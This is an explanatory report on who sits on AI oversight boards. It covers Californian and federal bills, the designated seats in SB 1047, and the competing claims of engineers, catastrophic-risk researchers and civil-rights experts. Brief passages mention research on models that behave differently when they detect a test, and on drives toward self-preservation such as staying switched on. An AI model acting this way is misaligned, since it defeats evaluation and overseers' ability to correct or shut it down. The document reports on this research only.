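# Who sits on AI oversight boards: appointments, expertise and political alignment

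## Which bodies oversee frontier AI, and which groups claim seats on them

An AI oversight body is a public board, office or panel that sets rules for frontier AI, tests it or advises a government about it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the systems built on them. Very few companies make these models. SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts extra duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

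Since 2024, lawmakers in Congress and several states have proposed bodies to oversee frontier AI companies. Every proposal has to settle who will serve on these bodies, and the people who want seats disagree about what the danger is.

### Four kinds of body

Politicians use the word "board" for bodies with very different powers. The useful test is what a body can make a company do.

As of December 2026, Congress has not created a rule-making board for frontier AI, meaning one that can write standards companies must follow. The nearest proposal is the AI Safety Board that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass in the Senate on 29 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would have sat inside the Commerce Department, set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and had access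 to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

A testing office examines models and reports its findings, but it can't order a company to change anything. The US office is a small Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

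An advisory panel has even less power, since officials are free to ignore it. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one such panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A different bill that Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" that was advisory despite its name. The board would have developed evaluation methods and best practices under the procedures that govern federal advisory committees. The bill itself would have required companies to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release, but the board could not have added to that requirement. By September, Warner was asking for a board with binding authority.

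Licensed private auditors are another kind of oversight body. California calls them "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and the state's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets out how a firm can become one. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, so no firm is an IVO yet. Developers are not required to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

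Other legislators want audits to carry more legal force. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A draft federal bill would go further by having the federal testing centre license the auditors and by penalising developers $1 million per violation for failing to report a hazard the auditors discovered, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

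### The groups that want seats

Five groups appear repeatedly in these bills and in the arguments about them. Many people could claim to belong to two or three of these groups.

Machine-learning engineers and academics build and study the models. Their concerns vary, but they are best placed to worry about ordinary technical failures, in which a system passes its tests and then misbehaves in use, because they know how training works and what test scores leave out.

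Catastrophic-risk researchers, often called "the AI safety community", study how advanced AI could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a researcher resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warned that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This group brings practice in looking for things a developer would prefer not to find, such as a model that can help with a bioweapon or one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

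AI ethics and civil-rights experts start from systems already in use, such as a hiring filter that marks down women's CVs or the face-recognition match that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in 2020. They know discrimination law and what happens to the people these systems affect, which a laboratory test of a model won't show. Their position in Washington has weakened. In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil-rights and privacy safeguards with a memorandum that tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

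Company executives worry about conflicting rules and about losing ground to competitors, although the heads of the leading developers now also publicly warn of catastrophe. Only they know what their unreleased models do, what has gone wrong with them, and what safety work costs. They do not act as a bloc. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion law on auditors, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, arguing that they could fragment the rules.

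National-security officials worry about hostile states and terrorists. When five senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, Senator Angus King's office listed the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. National-security officials also have classified intelligence about what adversaries are attempting. Warner's July bill put such emphasis on access to this intelligence that it would have removed any board member who failed to get a security clearance.

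### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and funding network that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and its early recommendations included malaria nets, for which donors can estimate the lives saved per dollar. Some members then argued that the same arithmetic favours preventing human extinction, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. They argued that advanced AI was one of the more likely causes. Hardly any other funder took this seriously at the time, so EA donors paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risk and for the careers of many people who now count as experts in it.

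The biggest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

A catastrophic-risk researcher appointed to a public board may never have worked for an AI company and still depend for a salary on a small circle of donors, some of whom, including Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Critics conclude that a seat for an "independent" safety expert could in practice go to one faction with an indirect financial interest. Defenders usually reply that someone had to fund the work before governments would, and that the source of a grant doesn't determine whether a finding is correct. That seems right, and it is a reason to read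 the research, but a legislature filling a seat is choosing a person and has good reason to ask who funds them.

### Why membership is harder to settle than in older fields

Nobody needs a licence to practise AI engineering. In the United States an engineer who signs off the plans for a public bridge generally has to hold a state licence, and so does a surgeon, which means a legislature that wants either on a board can write "licensed" into the law and move on. AI offers no such shortcut. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", and the enacted text never defines the second phrase. (An earlier version would have set up a state commission with a specified membership, as the amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records, but legislators took it out.)

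Supporters of private auditing compare it with accountancy. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as proof that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest. The comparison is weaker on credentials, because accountants sit standard examinations and apply agreed rules, while the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, by the Coalition's own account, is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. From 2029, Xinhua reported, California will bar anyone outside a new official registry from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law.

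A second difficulty is that the companies a board would regulate hold much of the relevant knowledge. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, described the engineers, researchers and executives building AI as the people "who understand the technology best", and proposed a commission drawn from both the public and private sectors. The federal road-safety agency can crash-test a car and publish the result, but an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, and outsiders see only as much of it as the developer or a statute allows. The gap is wider because the testing centre, CAISSI, has a small budget, which ABC News gave as $10 million a year. A failed California bill of 2024, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), initially covered newly trained models only if the training cost more than $100 million,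 so the centre's annual budget is less than a tenth of the cost of training any one of those models.

A board may therefore need people from AI companies to understand what it is overseeing, but filling it with them risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, or one part of that industry. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's September bill, had the same worry about letting the companies regulate themselves. Roll Call quoted him asking whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholder profit.

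The most basic problem is that experts disagree about which AI harms are real, or at least which deserve a board's time. Members of an aviation safety board agree that their purpose is to prevent crashes, but AI oversight has no equivalent shared aim. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 reflected the same dispute. He said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, by the New York legislators Gounardes and Bores, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning of large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI itself. That one list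 could support appointing a labour economist, a virologist or a machine-learning researcher.

People judge who is qualified for a board by which harms they think matter, and the members they choose then decide which harms the board investigates. For example, biosecurity specialists will commission tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen, while civil-rights lawyers will ask to see hiring data. A new board has no precedents to constrain its members, so choosing them may come close to choosing its policy, as the groups competing for seats appear to believe.

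### Timeline

- **April 2019:** Google scraps an outside AI ethics council about a week after announcing it, following staff protests over one member.
- **November 2023:** The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute, the original form of the federal testing centre.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which would have created a California regulatory board for frontier AI.
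- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- **9 September 2026:** Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on private AI auditors.
- **29 September 2026:** Cruz blocks Warner's AI Safety Board on the day that technology executives sign a voluntary safety commitment with Trump.

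## What counts as expertise in AI safety: three competing claims

SB 813 does not define "AI safety experts," and researchers could not have given California's legislators a ready-made definition. Engineers, catastrophic-risk researchers and civil-rights experts each have a serious argument that an oversight body needs their kind of knowledge most, or at least as much as any other. These arguments depend partly on who knows what, which several research teams have tried to measure, and partly on what "safety" means.

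### What "AI safety" covers

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists draw a line around their field to secure authority and funding for the people inside it. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed the practical side of science when arguing against clergymen and its theoretical side when competing with engineers. People who define AI safety also draw the line in different places.

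Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took a broad view of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed the references of eleven influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make an image classifier fail on a blurred photograph. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed human extinction. They concluded that AI safety continues the safety engineering already practised in aviation and medicine. But their search left out most preprints and the web forums where catastrophic-risk researchers do much of their arguing, so it will have undercounted that group.

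*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a much narrower definition, taken from the leading developers' own safety frameworks. It counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total over that period, overtaking AI ethics papers (6.0%) in 2025. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these topics dominate the public case for the field. Most of the others were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) or alignment training. Conference proceedings leave out what laboratories post on their own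 websites, so there is more research on catastrophic risk than the 28 papers suggest.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for removing the line. It counts any effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI as safety work, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Under this definition, a lawyer who litigates cases about biased hiring software could fill a seat reserved for a safety expert, which the developers' definition would not allow. If a legislature does not define the phrase, whoever makes the appointment decides which definition applies.

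### The argument for technical experts

One claim is that people who build or test models should hold most of a board's seats. On this view, a board can't regulate a model without knowing what the model can do, and only those people can judge that.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but the second depends on what "judge" means. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to follow and challenge the people who do that work without being able to do it oneself. Collins had acquired interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a later test, he and a specialist answered the same technical questions in writing, and most expert judges could not tell whose answers were whose.

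If outsiders can learn a field that well, a board might manage with a few engineers, a capable testing staff, and other members who know enough to question both. Engineers can reasonably reply that Collins studied one field for decades, whereas AI systems change within months. A part-time board member who learned the subject three years ago may not notice what a company's test report leaves out, because spotting an omission usually takes experience running such tests.

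Another objection is that people who know how to build something don't necessarily know how it could go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with quite different goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.

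These figures are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem, because the questions partly tested vocabulary. 41% of the same respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. About half agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, so some of them probably accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without recognising its name. Field's abstract also understates familiarity by reporting that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well.

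Many engineers also take the danger seriously. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In an older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, although only 15% called themselves very familiar with it. In a similar survey in 2016, 47% wanted safety to have more priority, but the two surveys may have defined safety differently.

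Some critics doubt that technical experts can speak freely. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. An engineer could reply that this is a reason for disclosure and recusal, and that excluding everyone with industry ties would also exclude most of the people who have worked on the largest models. That reply is partly right, because any body that reviews frontier models needs people who have tested them. The case for giving those people a majority is weaker, because testing can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

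### The argument for catastrophic-risk researchers

People who build models learn about the failures that models have already had. The disasters that worry catastrophic-risk researchers have not happened, and once they do, it might be too late to apply the lessons. Foreseeing them is therefore a separate skill, which a small group has practised for about two decades and most engineers have not. If a board exists mainly to prevent the worst outcomes, this group should lead it.

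The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field also quotes, calls the two habits of mind the "engineering approach" and the "philosophy approach". In the engineering approach, researchers start from problems in existing systems and ask which could get worse. In the philosophy approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems and tolerate thought experiments that sound implausible today.

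Field's respondents divided along similar lines. They rated the claim that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they have never read the research.

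That would be a strong argument for this group's expertise, but the data only weakly support it. The survey included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, rather than the other way round. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but views would probably have changed more if ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement.

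A sceptic could also ask how anyone would recognise this skill. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but someone who predicts an unprecedented catastrophe gets no such feedback, so a board has no track record to help it tell a good forecaster from a confident one. Catastrophic-risk researchers would answer that they now do experiments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes how they make speculative risks tangible, for instance by setting up a small artificial situation in which a model misbehaves in the feared way, or by showing that such behaviour is possible. Outsiders can repeat these experiments and dispute what they mean. This answers the sceptic where researchers can stage the danger in a laboratory, but it helps much less in judging claims about how likely that danger is in the world.

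In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues worry instead about how AI safety researchers form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a university reading group, take a job at an AI company in order to reduce AI risk, and follow the research on the community's forums. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund made grants to many of the people and organisations involved, before his exchange went bankrupt.

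A board could mistake agreement among three members who came up through the same programmes for three independent opinions. Defenders can fairly reply that epidemiologists also share methods, journals and funders, and that nobody distrusts their agreement for that reason. Universities also couldn't have hosted all of this work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of chips, but the breakthroughs that followed came from companies. The same article concedes that researchers who built their own intellectual world may have lost some of academia's strengths. Criticism from strangers is presumably one of them, and a board that appoints from this group could compensate by sending its members' claims to outside reviewers.

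The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a far more hostile argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping belief systems: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four look forward to technology that remakes human beings or spreads them through space, and the other three add a style of reasoning and a concern for the far future. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read the movement's leading figures, drew on investigative reporting about its money, and compared both with the history of eugenics. They conclude that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, descends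 from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also argue that its proponents use the language of safety to evade accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents this charge alongside their paper.

If they are right, catastrophic-risk researchers would not act as a check on the AI companies, because both belong to one movement whose fear of a dangerous AGI drives its members to build AGI first. Giving these researchers a board seat would in effect give industry a second one.

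An idea's origins don't show that it is false, though. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous whatever its tester believes about the far future. Origins matter more for trust and conflicts of interest, and Gebru and Torres have a point there, since the people and the money do overlap. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) replies more generally to the TESCREAL critique. People can share a concept, such as justice or AI safety, while holding very different conceptions of it. Someone who objects to the TESCREAL conception of AI safety can argue for a better one without treating everyone who works on safety as tainted.

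A more common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this "distraction argument" as explicit premises and a conclusion. Any version of it depends on the factual premise that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other, and Silva and Oduro's counts offer some evidence on that. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% while safety papers multiplied. So safety research does not seem to have displaced ethics research at the conferences. The situation may be different at companies. Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major developers were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms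 from existing products.

### The argument for civil-rights and social-science experts

Before a model is tested, someone has to decide which harms to test for, and that is a judgement about values, over which engineers have no special authority. SB 53, for example, sets its casualty threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, a figure that does not follow from anything in machine learning. The people whom AI systems affect, and the experts who study or represent them, also have evidence that laboratories lack. Supporters of this view conclude that these experts should have as much weight as technical ones. *AI safety on whose terms?* similarly argues that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself, can limit the dangers.

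Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), about scientific advisers to American regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency, supports the point about values. She found that agencies kept asking advisers questions that mixed fact with policy, such as whether uncertain evidence was good enough to justify a rule. Advisers often protected their authority by presenting the whole answer as science.

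In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety papers used the kinds of evidence that laboratories lack less often than ethics papers did. About 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits, compared with roughly 10%, 5% and 5% of ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts. That comparison is a little unfair, because a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, and the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics.

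The study's most telling evidence doesn't depend on those labels. In several papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, harmed speakers of African American English. They published these side effects of safety measures as ethics research. A board whose members read only safety papers might never hear of them.

Collins and Evans asked when people without credentials count as experts. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout reached the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists gave sheep farmers bad advice, partly because they ignored what the farmers knew about local conditions and how their sheep grazed. Collins and Evans counted the farmers as experts because of that knowledge, and being affected by the fallout would not have been enough.

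The same test helps clarify the role of community advocacy groups, which supporters of this claim have left open. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting that Stanford hosted in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much AI safety work, but adds that their precise role is unclear. A tenants' association that has logged hundreds of wrongful refusals by a screening algorithm has knowledge that a board needs. A group that such software might affect one day has a right to be heard, but a board can hear it without giving it a seat.

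One objection is that if choosing which harms to address is a question of values, civil-rights experts have no special authority over it either, and elected legislators should decide. In practice, legislators leave gaps that board members fill. Civil-rights lawyers can also reply that they aren't proposing their own values, because legislatures have already banned discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and someone on the board has to know what those bans require of an AI system.

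Engineers tend to have a more practical complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion may be right and still give a developer nothing specific to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It is true of some of the literature, but ethics researchers have also produced bias audits and "model cards" (short standard documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails), and a regulator could require either now.

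Catastrophic-risk researchers object to the word "equal". Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was asked about present-day dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once humanity is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter". If the chance of extinction is one in ten, it is hard to see why wrongful refusals should get the same share of a board's time, but if it is one in a million, Tegmark's answer is much less convincing. Nobody knows the probability, and experts' estimates run from almost zero to 99%. Civil-rights experts can reply that the harms they study are certain and documented, and that a board which waits for the extinction question to be settled will ignore those harms in the meantime. That is a good reason to give them seats, but it doesn't establish how many they should have.

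### How rarely the two research communities work together

A board's job would be easier if it could appoint people who know both the safety and ethics literatures. To find out how common such people are, Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped their co-authorships. They found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined people in the same category. Only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% that randomly shuffled labels would give.

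The gap between the safety and ethics communities is real, but some of Roytburg and Miller's own figures suggest that "schism", their word for it, is too strong. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had both safety and ethics keywords across their work. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration arises because a few prolific people dominate any network of co-authors.

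Engaging with the other side's arguments seems to be much rarer than working on both subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score almost all of 3,555 safety and ethics papers on how far each dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Much of this is ordinary specialisation, just as most cardiology papers don't discuss cancer. Only 59 papers took the other field's concerns seriously and tried to combine them with their own. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, although this was rare in both (1.5% against 0.3%). The categories leave room for judgement, and the two researchers' own ratings matched the model's only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their scores.

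The same study found that researchers in both fields share many concerns, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Members from the two sides could therefore agree on much of a board's routine work, such as demanding better tests and more access. They would be more likely to disagree about which harms to put first.

### Google's advisory council, 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) lasted nine days. It was a company panel with no legal powers, but the public dispute over it was about what qualifies someone to advise on AI.

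The council grew out of a staff revolt that forced Google to retreat from a military contract. The company then adopted AI principles, which, Time reported, the council was supposed to help it put into practice. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced eight members on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). He said they would provide "diverse perspectives". They would meet four times that year and consider subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

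Most of them had an evident claim to technical or ethical expertise. Bubacarr Bah was an applied mathematician, De Kai a researcher in language processing, and Dyan Gibbens the head of a company that made autonomous systems. Alessandro Acquisti studied privacy, Joanna Bryson was a longtime figure in AI ethics, and Luciano Floridi was a philosopher of digital ethics. Nobody on the list was there as a catastrophic-risk researcher. The other two members were William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker introduced James as a public policy expert focused on free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom and national defence. He mentioned no work on technology and didn't explain why Google had picked her. Heritage had close ties to the Trump administration, and Google most likely picked her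 for political balance.

Acquisti announced on 30 March that he had declined his invitation, and a staff petition against James followed the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Fortune (2019) dated the employees' open letter to 1 April and quoted its description of her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". ABC7 News' *Google dissolves artificial intelligence ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported more than 2,000 employee signatures, while Common Dreams (2019) reported nearly 2,500, plus more than 300 from outside experts and advocates. Google closed the council on 4 April, adding a note to Walker's announcement that said the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

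The employees objected to James's values. Her lack of a background in AI can't have been the main problem, because Burns had no more of one, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* named only James and Gibbens as controversial, Gibbens because of her company's defence work. The employees had reason to think values were relevant, because the council was going to advise on facial recognition and fairness, where a system's mistakes can harm the groups whose legal protections Heritage opposed.

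This is a problem for the civil-rights claim, because if board members make judgements about values, conservatives can ask for some of the seats, and a large part of the American public shares James's politics. The best reply is that protection from discrimination is a minimum condition for taking part, and that a member who rejects a group's claim to protection can't fairly weigh harm to that group. Conservatives could answer that this lets one side decide who is eligible to disagree with it. Neither side can settle that dispute by appealing to AI expertise.

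Google made the dispute over James harder to resolve by announcing names without saying what each seat was for. If it had reserved a seat for someone who could speak for conservative opinion, it could have defended having that seat while reconsidering who should fill it. Without that distinction, either keeping James or dropping her would have looked like taking sides, and Google closed the whole council, ending the appointments of six other people who had accepted.

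## How bills divide board seats among kinds of expert

Google never explained what each seat on its council was for. Legislators usually do, by creating designated seats, which the law reserves for a stated kind of member. California's SB 1047 is the most detailed American attempt to do this for frontier AI. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so its board never formed, but members of Congress who want a federal board have since faced many of the same choices.

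### The nine seats in SB 1047

The final text of *SB 1047* would have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members from January 2026.

| Seat | Who would have filled it |
|---|---|
| A member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| A member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
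| An expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members of any background | Senate Rules Committee |

(Open-source developers release models that anyone can download and modify.)

The three specialist seats, for experts in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety, roughly match the dangers the bill lists. The July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from one of those weapons, a hugely destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a comparable disaster caused by a model acting with little human supervision, or something equally grave. The list didn't include discrimination,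 and the bill reserved no seat for a civil-rights expert. Putting a civil-rights lawyer on the board would have required changing the board's purpose or persuading the Senate Rules Committee to use one of its two unrestricted seats.

The same bill did include such people in another body, a 14-member consortium that would design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its members would be drawn from a pool that included labour unions, ethicists and consumer-rights advocates. These groups could have helped decide how California shared out computing power if the legislature had funded the cluster, but the bill gave them no reserved role in regulating dangerous models.

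Each year, the Government Operations Agency, the state body that would have housed the board, would have written the computing thresholds that determine which models the law covers, binding audit requirements, and guidance on preventing critical harms. The board's main power was that none of these could take effect without its approval. It could not penalise companies, because enforcement belonged to the attorney general and the courts.

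Members also had to be free of direct and indirect outside influence and take instructions from nobody. They could not hold a job incompatible with their duties or have a financial interest, on appointment or later, in any entity the board regulated. These rules use nearly the same words as the law California voters approved in 2020 to create the state's privacy agency, and the drafters seem to have borrowed much of them from it.

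The financial test fits badly with the industry seat. A salary from Google or OpenAI is a financial interest on any ordinary reading, and so is a shareholding of any size, because the bill set no minimum. The industry member would therefore have had to come from a company too small for the bill to cover, or to have left a large one and sold their shares. Such a person can explain how AI businesses work but may know little about the biggest developers' unreleased models, and that knowledge is the best reason to have an industry seat.

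A safety researcher funded by Coefficient Giving would probably have passed the financial test, because Coefficient Giving is a funder, not a developer. Critics of effective altruism could have pointed to the ban on "indirect" influence, but the clause didn't define such influence or specify who would judge it.

### How the California board changed

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology and did not create a board.

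*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill, explains why the board appeared in June. The committee also wanted to let the Division accredit the auditors that developers would have to hire and adjust the computing thresholds. The Division would then have decided both which companies the law covered and how strictly to hold them to it. The committee thought an office with so much discretion needed supervision, so it proposed a five-member board, hoping that a mix of perspectives at the top would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

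The governor would have picked three of the five members, one each from the open-source community, industry and academia. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would have picked one each, with no required background. No member had to know about catastrophic risk, even though the bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a non-profit best known for warning about extinction from AI.

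The open-source seat could bring in knowledge, but it also seems meant to reassure developers of open models that someone on the board would object on their behalf. These developers feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would make them answerable for copies they no longer controlled, and the committee narrowed the requirement in the same set of amendments that created the board.

Opponents seem to have cared more about what companies would have to do than about who sat on the board. The trade associations against the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Commerce objections that the committee quoted were about the shutdown requirement and an exemption that developers would have had to claim before training a model, when they couldn't yet test it.

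Wiener promised the committee that he would add detail to the board's structure, and by late August the board had nine seats. The amended bill dropped the Division, as Anthropic had asked in July, and assigned the Government Operations Agency to write regulations. The three specialist seats were all new. Two seats for AI academics, both appointed by the Speaker, replaced the governor's academic seat and the Speaker's unrestricted one, and the Rules Committee gained a second unrestricted seat. The share of seats for industry and open-source developers fell from two of five to two of nine.

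So the board gained expertise on catastrophes but lost direct control over a specialist staff. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much the agency's officials would have listened to the board before sending it a draft, since a board that can only approve or reject can often influence a draft by making clear in advance what it will reject. The veto did not resolve who should sit on the board. Newsom mentioned the board in his message only to describe it, and the larger campaign against the bill was about other issues.

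### Warner's Risk Board

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, listed as S. 5061 in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, divides board seats mainly by who chooses the members. It was part of a package, described in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), that also covered jobs and infrastructure. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

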